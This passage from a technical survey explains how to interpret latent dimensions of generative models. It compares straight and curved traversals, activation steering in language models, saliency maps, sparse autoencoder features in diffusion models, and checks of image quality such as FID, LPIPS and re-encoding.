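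Local directions do not tell us how to get from one chosen code to another. For that we can look for a geodesic, the shortest path when the cost of movement depends on place and direction. If a path is $\gamma(t)$ and the matrix $G$ sets the cost at each point, the length is

$$L=\int_0^1\sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top G(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)}\,dt$$

If $G=I$ everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line. Making $G$ large where codes are rare makes the shortest path go around empty regions. Setting $G=J^\top J$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, makes a path's length measure the total change in the image along it. The last two choices can give different paths, because the image may change slowly across a region that contains no codes.

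*Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* finds density-based paths without solving this integral. It covers the two-dimensional latent space with a lattice of points and connects each point to its close neighbours. Each connection has a weight that depends on the ratio of the density at one point to the density at the next, so moving from a dense region to a sparse one carries a high weight. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes in a network, then finds the path between two points with the lowest total weight.

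The model has no encoder. To estimate density, it calculates how likely each lattice point is to have produced each image and averages the results over the dataset.

Suppose the penalty for each step is the density ratio. Stepping from a density of 1 to one of 0.01 adds a penalty of 100, so a detour of 50 steps through a dense region has a lower total penalty than crossing a narrow gap. But inside an empty region of even density, each further step adds only 1, the same as in a dense region. The penalty for crossing a wide gap is therefore little more than for a narrow one. A penalty based on the density itself would avoid this problem.

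For handwritten digits, the abrupt changes noted earlier occur in the sparse gaps between groups, so avoiding the gaps should also give smoother rows of images. In a model of gerbil calls, the decoded sound changed abruptly across a gap but little alongside it. If a gap completely separates two groups, every path between them must cross it. The paper shows one of its optimal paths as a row of images but does not score the images' quality.

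A lattice quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 points along each axis, it has 10,000 points in two dimensions, a million in three and $10^{20}$ in ten.

| Method | What it needs | Evidence about the images |
|---|---|---|
| Local Basis | Mapping network or early generator layers, and the input code | FID for 10,000 faces at each path length |
| Limited steps in all local directions | Mapping network and the input code | FID over 500 steps in six models |
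| Local principal components | Many sample codes, from an encoder or by sampling a GAN | Accuracy in latent space, and a user study |
| Density-based shortest path | Density estimate in two or three dimensions | Example images |

### Straight and curved paths inside language models

Researchers have found the same problem in language models. A language model represents its input as activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Steering replaces or shifts these numbers partway through, and the remaining layers turn the result into probabilities for the next word, much as a decoder turns a code into an image.

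In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer, reduced the averages to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days in order. They then moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

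Probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than every valid answer near the middle of the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs were by adding up their distance from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the curved paths were 2.8 times closer to ordinary outputs. However, the curve has a built-in advantage because it passes through the average activation for every answer along the way.

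Their experiment with images is closer to a latent traversal. They trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives up a hill. The network encodes each frame as 64 numbers, and the codes for different car positions form a curve that folds back on itself. Along a straight path between the codes for two positions, the decoded frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to the end position. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. This comparison is a judgement by eye on a very simple scene.

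A straight path can also change a property it was meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. They then steered its activations to try to raise the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. A straight path reached the new mean but made the predicted spread much larger. A path along the curve of ordinary activations kept the predictions closer to the intended distribution. Someone who saw only the straight path might conclude that the direction controls both mean and spread.

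Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the answers and their order to fit the curves. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, learned the geometry from data instead. They trained an encoder so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the difference between the model's output probabilities, then searched for the shortest path by that measure. The method needs a list of possible answers, but not their order or a label for each prompt. The table gives their results on the same four tasks, where lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

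| Task | Number of answers | Straight line | Curve fitted to labels | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | about 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path was much more natural for weekdays and months, but less so for letters and ages. The labelled curve did about as well as the straight line, which conflicts with the earlier study for unclear reasons. In these runs, the straight and labelled paths often failed to steer the model at all. On the weekday task, fewer than 5% of the points along them made any weekday the most likely next word.

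The methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers, while the other two replaced only the part within 64 principal components. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted learned paths to those 64 components, the paths did no better than the straight line on the cases tested. Some of the learned path's advantage on weekdays and months may therefore come from replacing more of the activation rather than from following a better curve.

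### The meaning can change along the path

A curved path stays realistic by changing direction, so a label based on the row's starting direction can stop being accurate. On the ring, a path from (2, 0) starts by raising the second number. A quarter of the way round, at (0, 2), it is lowering the first number and leaving the second unchanged. Every code on the path is ordinary, but the label "raises the second number" no longer describes the change.

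The Local Basis procedure can drift in this way because it compares each new direction with the previous one rather than the first. If each piece of the path turned 5 degrees the same way, 18 pieces would turn it by a right angle. The limited steps of the 2023 study also gradually turned away from their target.

Choi and colleagues met this problem when they tried to make faces look older. They took a direction for "old" from StyleCLIP, a method that finds StyleGAN edits from text. Moving straight in this direction added only wrinkles, and the image soon collapsed. When they followed a curved path and used the direction only to choose the first step, the image quality held but the faces did not reliably age. Choosing the local direction closest to "old" at every step made the faces older and kept the image quality.

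This correction keeps the path near its label, but it doesn't determine exactly what changes. With random step lengths between 0.05 and 0.15, the same face aged in several different ways. That variety is welcome in an editing tool, but in an explanation it means one row shows only one of the ways a face can look older.

A curved path usually changes many latent dimensions together, so, as with the joint moves described earlier, it is hard to attribute a change in the image to any one of them. It helps to report under each image the angle between the path's current direction and its initial direction. Once the angle passes about 45 degrees, the rest of the row probably needs its own label. To explain a single dimension, several short rows from different starting codes may be more useful than one long curve, because each row can stay close to the direction named in its caption.

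## Explaining a latent factor by other means

Following a path, straight or curved, requires decoding an altered code, which can spoil the image. Some other explanations avoid this problem by using only real images and the encoder. However, they explain how the encoder sets a dimension's value, which is slightly different from how that value affects the decoder's images. For example, an encoder could give high values in one dimension to photographs of smiling people even if that dimension had no effect on the decoder's output.

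### Real images from both ends of a dimension

The simplest alternative is to encode a dataset, sort the images by their value in dimension $j$, and look at the first and last few dozen. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* does this to check the labels people give to dimensions after seeing traversals. For the dimension that controlled zoom in its lemon photographs, it shows the 27 images at each end, with each group making up roughly 1% of the dataset.

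Step size can't spoil photographs sorted along a latent dimension, but other properties may vary along the dimension too. In this dataset, most bad lemons appear in close-up and most good ones at a distance, so someone who saw only the sorted photographs might conclude that the dimension encodes the fruit's quality. The traversal makes zoom the more likely explanation because it keeps the other dimensions fixed.

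Sorting therefore has the same drawback as the joint moves in the section on correlation. In that section's example of two dimensions with a correlation of 0.95, the top 1% of images by the first dimension average about 2.7 on it and 2.5 on the second. One possible correction is to sort by the gap $r_j$ between an image's value in dimension $j$ and the value predicted from its other dimensions. The second dimension then averages zero at both ends, but the first averages only about 0.8 at the top end, so the difference we want to see is smaller too.

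Sorting images by a latent dimension always produces two ends, even if the dimension is nearly unused, and a viewer who expects a pattern may find one. Checking the variance of the encoder's means first can help show whether the dimension is used. The most extreme images may also be odd in other ways, so it helps to include a few from the quartiles and the middle.

For a GAN, we can generate several thousand images from ordinary random inputs and sort them by one input number, or by a coordinate along a principal component. These images come from the kind of codes the generator normally receives, and they show the generator's own behaviour. If the input numbers are independent, the others average out among the images at both ends of the ordering. The property shared by the images at one end may still be hard to spot, because they differ in many other ways.

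When the images have class labels, *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* helps decide which of many dimensions to inspect first by ranking them by how differently the classes are distributed along them. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one class would have to move to match those of another. In each of six datasets, the dimension that encoded an irrelevant cue ranked among the top three, out of 10 or 32.

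One of these cues was gender in a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. The paper compared its method with heatmaps of the image regions that a hair-colour classifier responded to. The traversal made the link with gender obvious. None of the heatmaps did, since they highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, and a property that affects the whole face is hard to recognise from a map of locations.

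### Which pixels a dimension responds to

A saliency map for latent dimension $j$ shows how strongly each pixel influences the value the encoder assigns to that dimension. The basic version is the gradient $\partial\mu_j/\partial p$, the rate at which the encoder's mean for dimension $j$ changes with pixel $p$. Computing it requires an encoder and an image, but no decoder.

In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) tested whether people can identify a dimension's role from such maps. They trained two kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, with three latent dimensions for handwritten digits and six for simple white shapes. They trained each kind 20 times at each of three values of β, which gave 120 models per dataset. They made the maps with Gradient Shap, which averages gradients over images between a reference image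 and the one being explained.

For each dataset, the model whose dimensions had the least similar maps should have been the easiest to interpret, but its maps were still hard to read. One dimension responded to a digit but hardly at all to a similar digit. Another responded to the inside of one square but only to the edges of the next. In some images, several dimensions responded to the same region.

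Increasing β to encourage disentanglement did not reliably make the maps of different dimensions more distinct. As β increased, the maps became slightly less similar for digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) but more similar for shapes (0.43). Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that separate factors need not depend on separate pixels. For example, an encoder can compute both the position and the size of a square from its edges, so two dimensions with different meanings may have nearly the same map.

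The maps do contain information about the encoder. In another test, Crabbé and van der Schaar combined the importance scores of all the latent dimensions and masked the pixels with the highest totals. This changed the code much more than masking random pixels did. The result suggests that the problem is more with interpreting the maps than with computing them, although the test did not cover single dimensions.

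Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, start from a property that already has a name. They average the codes of images with the property, subtract the average code of images without it, and call the result the concept vector $c$. An image with code $z$ then has the score

$$S=c\cdot z$$

and the map is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels. If $c$ is $e_j$, the score is just $z_j$ and the method gives an ordinary saliency map for dimension $j$. With other vectors, it can explain a property that the encoder spreads over many dimensions.

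The method was applied to a VAE with 400 latent dimensions, using 2,000 celebrity photographs for each property. The maps clearly highlighted eyebrows and hats. For smiles, the map depended on how the gradient was computed. One way of computing it emphasised the mouth and chin, and another the teeth and cheeks.

The maps showed dark features poorly. Brocki and Chung added a blue square to some photographs and a black square to others. In both cases, the score separated images with a square from images without one. But the map highlighted the blue square and little more than parts of the black square's edges. The maps also showed the frames of dark glasses poorly, so a dark area on such a map doesn't prove that the encoder ignores that part of the image.

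To see what the decoder does, which none of these maps shows, we can display column $j$ of its Jacobian as an image, with one colour for pixels that get brighter as the dimension increases and another for pixels that get darker. We can estimate this column from the two slightly shifted codes used earlier to measure sensitivity, which both stay close to the starting code. The colours help distinguish changes that happen in the same place. For example, when a white square grows, pixels brighten along all four edges, but when it moves right, they brighten along the right edge and darken along the left. The map covers only small changes, so it cannot show how a face would look after a large one.

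### Translating the code into named factors

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) uses an invertible network $T$ to translate the whole code $z$ into blocks of numbers, one for each named factor and one for everything else. To make an edit, we compute $T(z)$, change one block, apply $T^{-1}$ and decode the result. The original encoder and decoder stay unchanged, and applying $T$ and then $T^{-1}$ without an edit recovers the original code.

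Training pushes the translated numbers towards independent standard normal distributions. That alone gives none of them a name, so the method also needs pairs of images that share one factor, such as two photographs of the same species of animal. If $a$ and $b$ are the translated codes of such a pair, the model expects their blocks for the shared factor $F$ to be correlated:

$$b_F\sim N\left(\rho\,a_F,\;(1-\rho^2)I\right)$$

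where $\rho$ is a chosen correlation between 0 and 1. It expects all the other blocks to be independent. Only block $F$ can therefore explain what the two images have in common.

Collecting enough pairs can be a lot of work, so Esser and colleagues also generate pairs from two sketches. To define roundness, for instance, a user draws one sketch with mostly round curves and another with mostly angular ones. A style-transfer program then redraws every training image in both styles. This probably works better for factors that resemble a drawing style than for something like age.

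One autoencoder of coloured digits had 64 latent numbers, divided into a block of 12 for the digit, a block of 19 for colour and a block of 33 for everything else. The individual numbers within a block still have no names. For animal faces, combining the species block of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another produced an animal with the first photograph's species and the second one's direction of gaze.

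Esser and colleagues also trained $T$ without any pairs. In one figure, a straight path between two original codes decoded to images in which traces of two faces overlap, while a straight path between the translated codes decoded to convincing faces. Mapping the second path back to the original space bends it, like the paths in the previous section that curve to follow the data. The team also drew translated codes at random from a standard normal distribution, mapped them back and decoded them. For celebrity faces, the FID was 20.2, compared with 44.4 for an earlier method that uses two VAEs. This is good evidence that typical values in the translated space correspond to codes the decoder can turn into realistic images.

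The translation does not remove correlations between properties in the photographs. Esser and colleagues used the network trained without pairs to calculate a direction for beards from images with and without one, then moved four faces along it. The apparent gender of three faces also changed, which they attribute to the strong link between beards and gender in the data.

Editing this way still requires decoding an altered code. But to explain one original dimension, someone could compare $T(z)$ with $T(z+t\,e_j)$ and see which blocks change, without decoding anything. The step $t$ would have to be small enough to keep the code ordinary, since $T$ was trained only on ordinary codes.

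### Descriptions in words

Someone still has to describe what changes in each row of a traversal. In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to GPT-4-vision, a language model that can process images. They trained three kinds of VAE, each with six latent dimensions, on three simple datasets. They varied each dimension from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6 and asked GPT-4-vision several times to describe the images. The system returned the answer most similar to the others, or "no clear explanation" if the answers were not similar enough on average.

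The average similarity predicted well whether a person could see a pattern in a row. A row with a visible pattern scored higher than a row without one in 97% of possible pairs. However, the published figures correspond to 49 rows with a pattern and only 5 without, so this result depends heavily on those five.

The descriptions were less reliable. When a dimension changed several things at once, GPT-4-vision usually mentioned only one. It also described too many changes as changes of colour, and often missed changes in size, position and orientation. In one case, it reported a change in background colour when the walls of a room were turning.

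Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, extended the method by telling the model what to expect from the generator's design. For a VAE that is meant to be disentangled, it works as follows:

1. Write the design assumption as a formula. Here, the effect of one dimension should stay the same whatever the value of another.
2. Use a language model to turn the formula into an instruction, which explains that both rows of images share a pattern despite other differences.
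3. Vary the dimension from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5, which gives five images. Make a second row in the same way after changing another dimension.
4. Show both rows to a multimodal model with the instruction, and ask for one sentence about the pattern. The model may also answer that there is no clear pattern. Repeat the request several times.
5. Calculate the average similarity between the answers. If it is at least 0.2617, return the answer most similar to the others.

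They chose this threshold to match the judgements of three people, counting a row as explainable if at least two of them saw a clear pattern.

The same three people wrote reference descriptions, and the evaluation measured how closely the automated descriptions matched them. The table shows one measure of this match, ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are for GPT-4o and a β-TCVAE, a VAE whose training penalises dependence between latent dimensions.

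| Version | Coloured 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | White 2D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 29.8 | 37.1 | 16.2 |
| With selection by similarity | 31.7 | 32.7 | 18.7 |
| With the design instruction | 37.4 | 48.8 | 37.2 |
| With both | 49.1 | 55.7 | 37.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction. With the instruction in place, selecting consistent answers helped clearly on two datasets but hardly at all on the third. The benefit also depended on the model that wrote the descriptions. On the white shapes, the full method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 22.3 to 35.9, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's only from 15.4 to 17.3.

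These scores may overstate the gain in understanding. The annotators saw the same instructions as the model, so both may have borrowed the same phrases. The instructions also assume that the two rows share a pattern. If training did not disentangle the dimensions, they may not share one, and the instructions could encourage the model to invent it. Zhu, Choi and colleagues report that GPT-4o still struggled with fine facial features, positions and orientations. Newer multimodal models probably describe these better, but that doesn't correct a bad traversal.

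Suppose the dimension is the one from the earlier comparison of ranges, with a spread of 0.1. Four of the five images come from values 15 or 30 spreads from the mean and may be badly broken. A multimodal model might consistently describe a face that dissolves away from the middle of the row. Human annotators would probably give similar answers, because they see the same broken images. The system would return a confident and accurate description of the row, but the description wouldn't explain how the dimension affects normal images.

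Before asking for a description, we should therefore set the range from the dimension's percentiles, or from its conditional spread if the dimensions are correlated. We should also ask for a separate description of real images from the dimension's two ends. If the two descriptions disagree, we should examine the dimension further.

### Sparse features in large image generators

Large diffusion models have no short code like that of a VAE, so researchers look for interpretable factors in their activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

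$$h\approx\sum_i s_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a feature, and most of the coefficients $s_i$ are zero for any given input. Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed activations while keeping the coefficients sparse, for example by retaining only the largest ones (*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, 2026).

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, were the first to use this method to interpret a text-to-image diffusion model. They trained sparse autoencoders with 5,120 features on four parts of SDXL Turbo, using activations from 1.5 million prompts. To see what a feature does, a user marks an area of the image and adds the feature there with a multiplier $\alpha$:

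$$h'=h+\alpha f_i$$

The researchers also moved features between the two images in each of 296 pairs, such as a pig and a bunny. This allowed finer control than moving individual neurons or whole sets of activations. Features from one part of the network worked best for changing objects and details, while those from another worked better for colour, background and style.

The multiplier $\alpha$ has the same weakness as a fixed step in a traversal, because the same value can be a small change in one layer and a huge one in another. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also uses a scaling coefficient, but applies it to features in Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

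Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, set the strength relative to the size of ordinary activations. At each denoising step $t$, they add

$$\rho\,R(t)\,u$$

to the activations in the chosen area. Here, $u$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of the activations at the same layer and step in unaltered images. With $\rho=0.15$, the added change is 15% as long as a typical list of activations.

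This makes strengths comparable between layers and steps, but $\rho$ is not measured in standard deviations along the feature's direction. If a layer has 1,000 numbers per position that vary equally and independently around zero, the standard deviation in any one direction is about $R/32$, so a push of $0.15R$ covers almost five standard deviations. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this number will differ between features. A range based on each feature's usual coefficients would be closer to the percentile rule for latent dimensions.

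A larger push does not always strengthen the intended effect. In one example, Xu and colleagues doubled $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30. The target area did not match the requested description any better, but the rest of the image changed almost twice as much, as measured by LPIPS.

To find a suitable feature, they collect the 64 image patches that activate each feature most strongly, taking at most one per image. A network that compares images with text then matches the patches to a request such as "red dress". Subtracting the text representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" reduces the chance of choosing a feature that stands for dresses in general. The subtraction improved average results for all 15 sparse autoencoders tested in each of three generators.

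They tested the method on 1,000 requested changes to colour, material, pattern and other details. For comparison, they used a direction based on the activations from a second image, which the generator drew from a prompt describing the desired result. The best single features achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement from that direction. However, they tried several strengths for each request and reported the one with the highest score, so one fixed strength would probably do worse.

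Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of features. Among the 150 sparse autoencoders that Xu and colleagues trained, one accounted for 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of its features. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in enough images to collect 64 patches. *CASL* (2026) takes another approach, using labelled examples to link features to concepts that people have defined in advance, and then altering the activations to check the effect.

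That last check is necessary because a network may represent a property in a way that doesn't let us control it. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) found that eight vision models represent the direction from which a camera views a scene. In the image generator PixArt-α, this representation persisted when the objects' appearance changed, but altering it changed the objects and not the viewpoint. The patches that activate a feature show what it responds to. We can see what the feature does by adding it, but this carries the same risk of broken images as a latent traversal.

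| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Does it decode altered codes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from both ends | What do images with high or low values look like? | Encoder and dataset | No |
| Saliency map | Which pixels affect the encoded value? | Encoder | No |
| Concept saliency map | Which pixels affect the score for a named property? | Encoder, and images with and without the property | No |
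| Decoder change map | Where does a small change in the dimension alter the image? | Decoder and a starting code | Only slightly altered ones |
| Invertible translation | Which named factors does a code contain? | Image pairs or two sketches | Only for edits |
| Automated description | How can we put the change into words? | Traversal and a multimodal model | Yes |
| Patches for a sparse feature | What activates the feature? | Generator's activations for many images | No |
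| Adding a sparse feature | What does the feature do to the image? | Access to the generator's activations | Yes, in the form of altered activations |

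## Checking the images and the explanation

An explanation that relies on altered codes can fail because the images are unlike anything the decoder normally produces, or because the images are good but the viewer learns nothing from them. Checking the images first makes sense because broken ones cannot show what a dimension normally does.

### A procedure for one dimension

1. Decode the starting code without changing it. If the image is already blurred or distorted, the traversal is not to blame. If the decoder has some randomness, do this several times.
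2. Make three rows from this code. Use a fixed range such as −3 to 3, then two spreads on either side of the mean, then two conditional spreads on either side of the value that the other dimensions predict.
3. For each image, record how much it differs from the previous one, how realistic it looks, and the Mahalanobis distance of its code from the mean. Record the gap between the dimension and its predicted value too.
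4. Repeat from several dozen starting codes.
5. Do the same for other dimensions.

Suppose a dimension has a mean of 0, a spread of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.95 with one other dimension, so its conditional spread is about 0.16. The three rows all start from the mean code but end at very different places.

| Row | Range | End of the row, in spreads | End of the row, in conditional spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
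| Fixed | −3 to 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Scaled by spread | −1 to 1 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Scaled by conditional spread | −0.31 to 0.31 | 0.6 | 2 |

If the images break only in the fixed row, its range was probably too wide for the dimension's scale. If they also break in the second row but not in the third, correlation is a plausible cause. However, all three rows vary the same dimension along the same line through latent space and differ only in where they stop, so a shorter row will nearly always look better, whatever caused the damage.

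Comparing several dimensions gives stronger evidence. For each one, we can record where the images start to break, in raw units, in spreads and in conditional spreads. Suppose the images break at 9 along one dimension and at 0.3 along another, and the spreads are 3 and 0.1. Both then break at three spreads, so scale explains the difference. If the breaking points agree better in conditional spreads, correlation probably matters. If the breaking points disagree in all three units, we should look for another cause, such as a hole in the distribution.

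Measuring the jumps between neighbouring images helps to locate the break. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, did something similar with diffusion models. They moved in small steps from one random noise input to another, ran the generator on each input, and measured the distance $\Delta_k$ between consecutive results, using the final latent codes instead of pixels. They recorded the largest jump and the path's tortuosity,

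$$\tau=\frac{\sum_k\Delta_k}{D}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the first and last results. With the same pairs of noise inputs, prompts that pushed the model outside its usual distribution gave more tortuous paths and larger jumps than ordinary prompts did.

For a traversal, the largest jump is more useful than tortuosity, which can be high when measured in pixels even if nothing is wrong. If a white square 10 pixels wide slides 30 pixels to the right, one pixel at a time, each step changes 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5. The 30 steps add up to 134, but the first and last images are only 14.1 apart, so the tortuosity is 9.5 even though the row is flawless. A large jump shows which images to inspect, but it doesn't prove damage, since a dimension might switch cleanly from one object to another.

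### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The unchanged image is already poor | Weak reconstruction, or an unusual starting code | Try other starting codes, and compute their Mahalanobis distances |
| Nothing changes | An unused dimension, or a range that is too short | Check the variance of the encoder's means, then move from the 1st to the 99th percentile |
| The image suddenly collapses | A step too large for the dimension's scale, correlation with other dimensions, or a hole in the distribution | Express the breaking point in spreads and conditional spreads, and measure the distance to the nearest encoded codes |
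| Several properties change together | A dimension that mixes factors, or a step that reaches unfamiliar codes | Repeat with steps of a tenth of a spread |
| The change differs between starting codes | Interaction with the other dimensions, or a curved distribution | Compare the effect of a small step at many starting codes |

A sudden collapse of the image at a modest Mahalanobis distance suggests a hole in the latent space, like the pockets described earlier. *CoVAE* (2025) names such holes as the main reason VAEs generate relatively poor images. To test for one, we can divide each dimension by its spread, then compare the altered code's distance to its nearest encoded neighbour with the usual distance between encoded neighbours.

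When several properties change together, very small steps help to show whether the dimension mixes them or the step was too long. If head angle and hair colour both change within a tenth of a spread, the dimension mixes them at that starting code. If hair colour starts to change only near the end of the row, the step length is the more likely cause.

A change that differs between starting codes may reflect how the decoder really works. For example, GANSpace's wrinkle control aged adults but not children. In such cases, the explanation should state which starting codes it applies to, because an average over all of them would hide the difference.

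### What FID can miss

Realism is the hardest item in the procedure to record. For FID, we would have to decode the same position in the row from several thousand starting codes and calculate one score per position. The score is

$$\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}(C_1)+\mathrm{Tr}(C_2)-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left((C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $C_1$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference images' features, and $m_2$ and $C_2$ are those of the generated images.

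A traversal that works perfectly can raise this score. If changing a dimension removes the smile from every face, $m_2$ moves away from $m_1$ even though each face is flawless. One remedy is to compare against real images with a similar value in that dimension, but there may be too few of them near the ends of the row.

In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) show how strongly content can affect FID. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and compared them with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. More denoising steps improved the images' average score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but made FID worse.

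To find out why, they split FID into contributions from perpendicular directions in the space of 2,048 features. At 50 steps, one direction contributed 24.0% of the total. They matched it to descriptions of photographs and found that it mostly reflected how simple the composition was. The generated images tended to show one clear subject, while the COCO photographs were more cluttered. As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, about two thirds of the increase in FID came from this direction. FID therefore largely reflected what the pictures showed, which a traversal changes on purpose.

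FID can also overlook visible damage. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that training for object recognition encourages FID's network to ignore texture, sharpness and local coherence, which a bad step can ruin. In early tests by Heusel and colleagues, FID rose as distortions grew stronger, but Lee and Kim cite later work in which it fell.

The choice of dataset matters too. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) notes that the network learned from colour photographs, so it may be poorly suited to small greyscale digits. For faces, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models compared with human judgement. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the effect of image quality on the score depended on the reference dataset, even with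 a newer network and with a different distance between the feature distributions.

FID is still useful for comparing positions along the same row, because many of these biases affect every position. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) warns that FID can also behave inconsistently across sample sizes, so each position should have the same number of images.

### What LPIPS can miss

LPIPS measures how different two images look, not whether either one is good. If a row collapses at the third image and stays collapsed, the LPIPS distances between neighboring images may be large once and then small. The small distances would reassure someone who had not seen the images.

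It also doesn't show which property changed. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human judgements. They showed people three images and asked which one differed most in a named respect, such as colour, pose or background. Two randomly chosen answers to the same question agreed 67.5% of the time. LPIPS matched a randomly chosen person's answer 46.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. DreamSim, a newer measure trained on larger differences between images, reached 50.5%. Both measures produce the same result whichever property people are asked about, so neither could do very well.

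Their own model takes the property as a text prompt and came within 2.8 percentage points of the human figure. On outputs from 17 image-processing algorithms not seen in training, the gap was 10.0 points. A model like this could measure changes in head angle and identity separately along a row. But it does not fully separate properties. When comparing the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to a pair of something else.

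*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) explains that small changes of viewpoint can also give LPIPS scores that disagree with human judgements of quality, so a slight turn of the head may score worse than it looks. DreamSim may be a better choice for such changes, although an early assessment suggested that it penalises artefacts in prominent objects more than those in the background.

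Because of these weaknesses, it's worth asking a few people to judge the images one at a time, in random order and without knowing each image's position in the row. Half the images should be decoded from unchanged codes. If people call 20% of those damaged, a rate of 25% at the end of the row isn't very concerning, but a rate of 80% is.

### Encoding the output again

If the model has an encoder, we can decode an altered code, encode the resulting image and compare the new code with the one we started from. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, turned this into a test of how dimensions affect one another. Write $h(z)$ for the code after decoding and re-encoding, and $z^{(j)}$ for a code whose $j$-th number we have replaced with another ordinary value of that dimension. The response of dimension $k$ to dimension $j$ is

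$$M_{jk}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{average}\left(\left(h_k(z^{(j)})-h_k(z)\right)^2\right)}$$

If $M_{jj}$ is close to 0, the encoder cannot detect the change, which in a VAE often means posterior collapse. If it is close to 1, the encoder recovers the new value almost perfectly. The formula includes a factor of one half because the squared difference between two independent draws with variance 1 averages 2.

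A large $M_{jk}$ for two different dimensions suggests a link between them. In a β-VAE with 24 dimensions, trained on coloured 3D shapes, changing dimension 20 altered the re-encoded value of dimension 4, but not the other way round. The re-encoding test showed that the object's size depended mainly on dimension 20, although a standard score based on the encoder alone had associated size with dimension 4.

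Such a response can also be a sign that the altered code is off-distribution. An autoencoder often pulls an unusual code back towards ordinary ones, which can change several dimensions at once. A large difference between the altered code and its re-encoded version is therefore a reason to look at the image more closely.

The test can give false alarms, because an encoder may assign the wrong codes to good images. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, showed that a normally trained VAE does not reliably encode its own typical outputs back to the codes that produced them. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the image drifted. This happens because training adjusts the encoder only on the dataset's images. They corrected the problem by also training the encoder on the decoder's outputs, which can be done even after the VAE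 is trained and without the original data. Without that correction, we should first measure the re-encoding error for unchanged codes and worry only about errors well above it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the re-encoding error can be small for a code far from any real image. If an encoder exactly reverses a linear decoder, re-encoding returns every code unchanged, even one 100 spreads from the mean. The error can also vanish in the middle of a hole. At the centre of the ring-shaped distribution from earlier sections, the pulls towards opposite sides may cancel, so the code stays in place although no real image lies nearby. Leeb and colleagues observed that codes moved little both near the data and in regions between parts of it, and they distinguished the two cases by how the movement changes around a point.

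Repeatedly decoding a code and encoding the result gives more information than a single pass. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) repeated this until each code settled at a stable point. Under certain conditions, each round moves the code towards regions where codes are more common. They scored an image by how far its path was, on average, from the stable points that training images reach.

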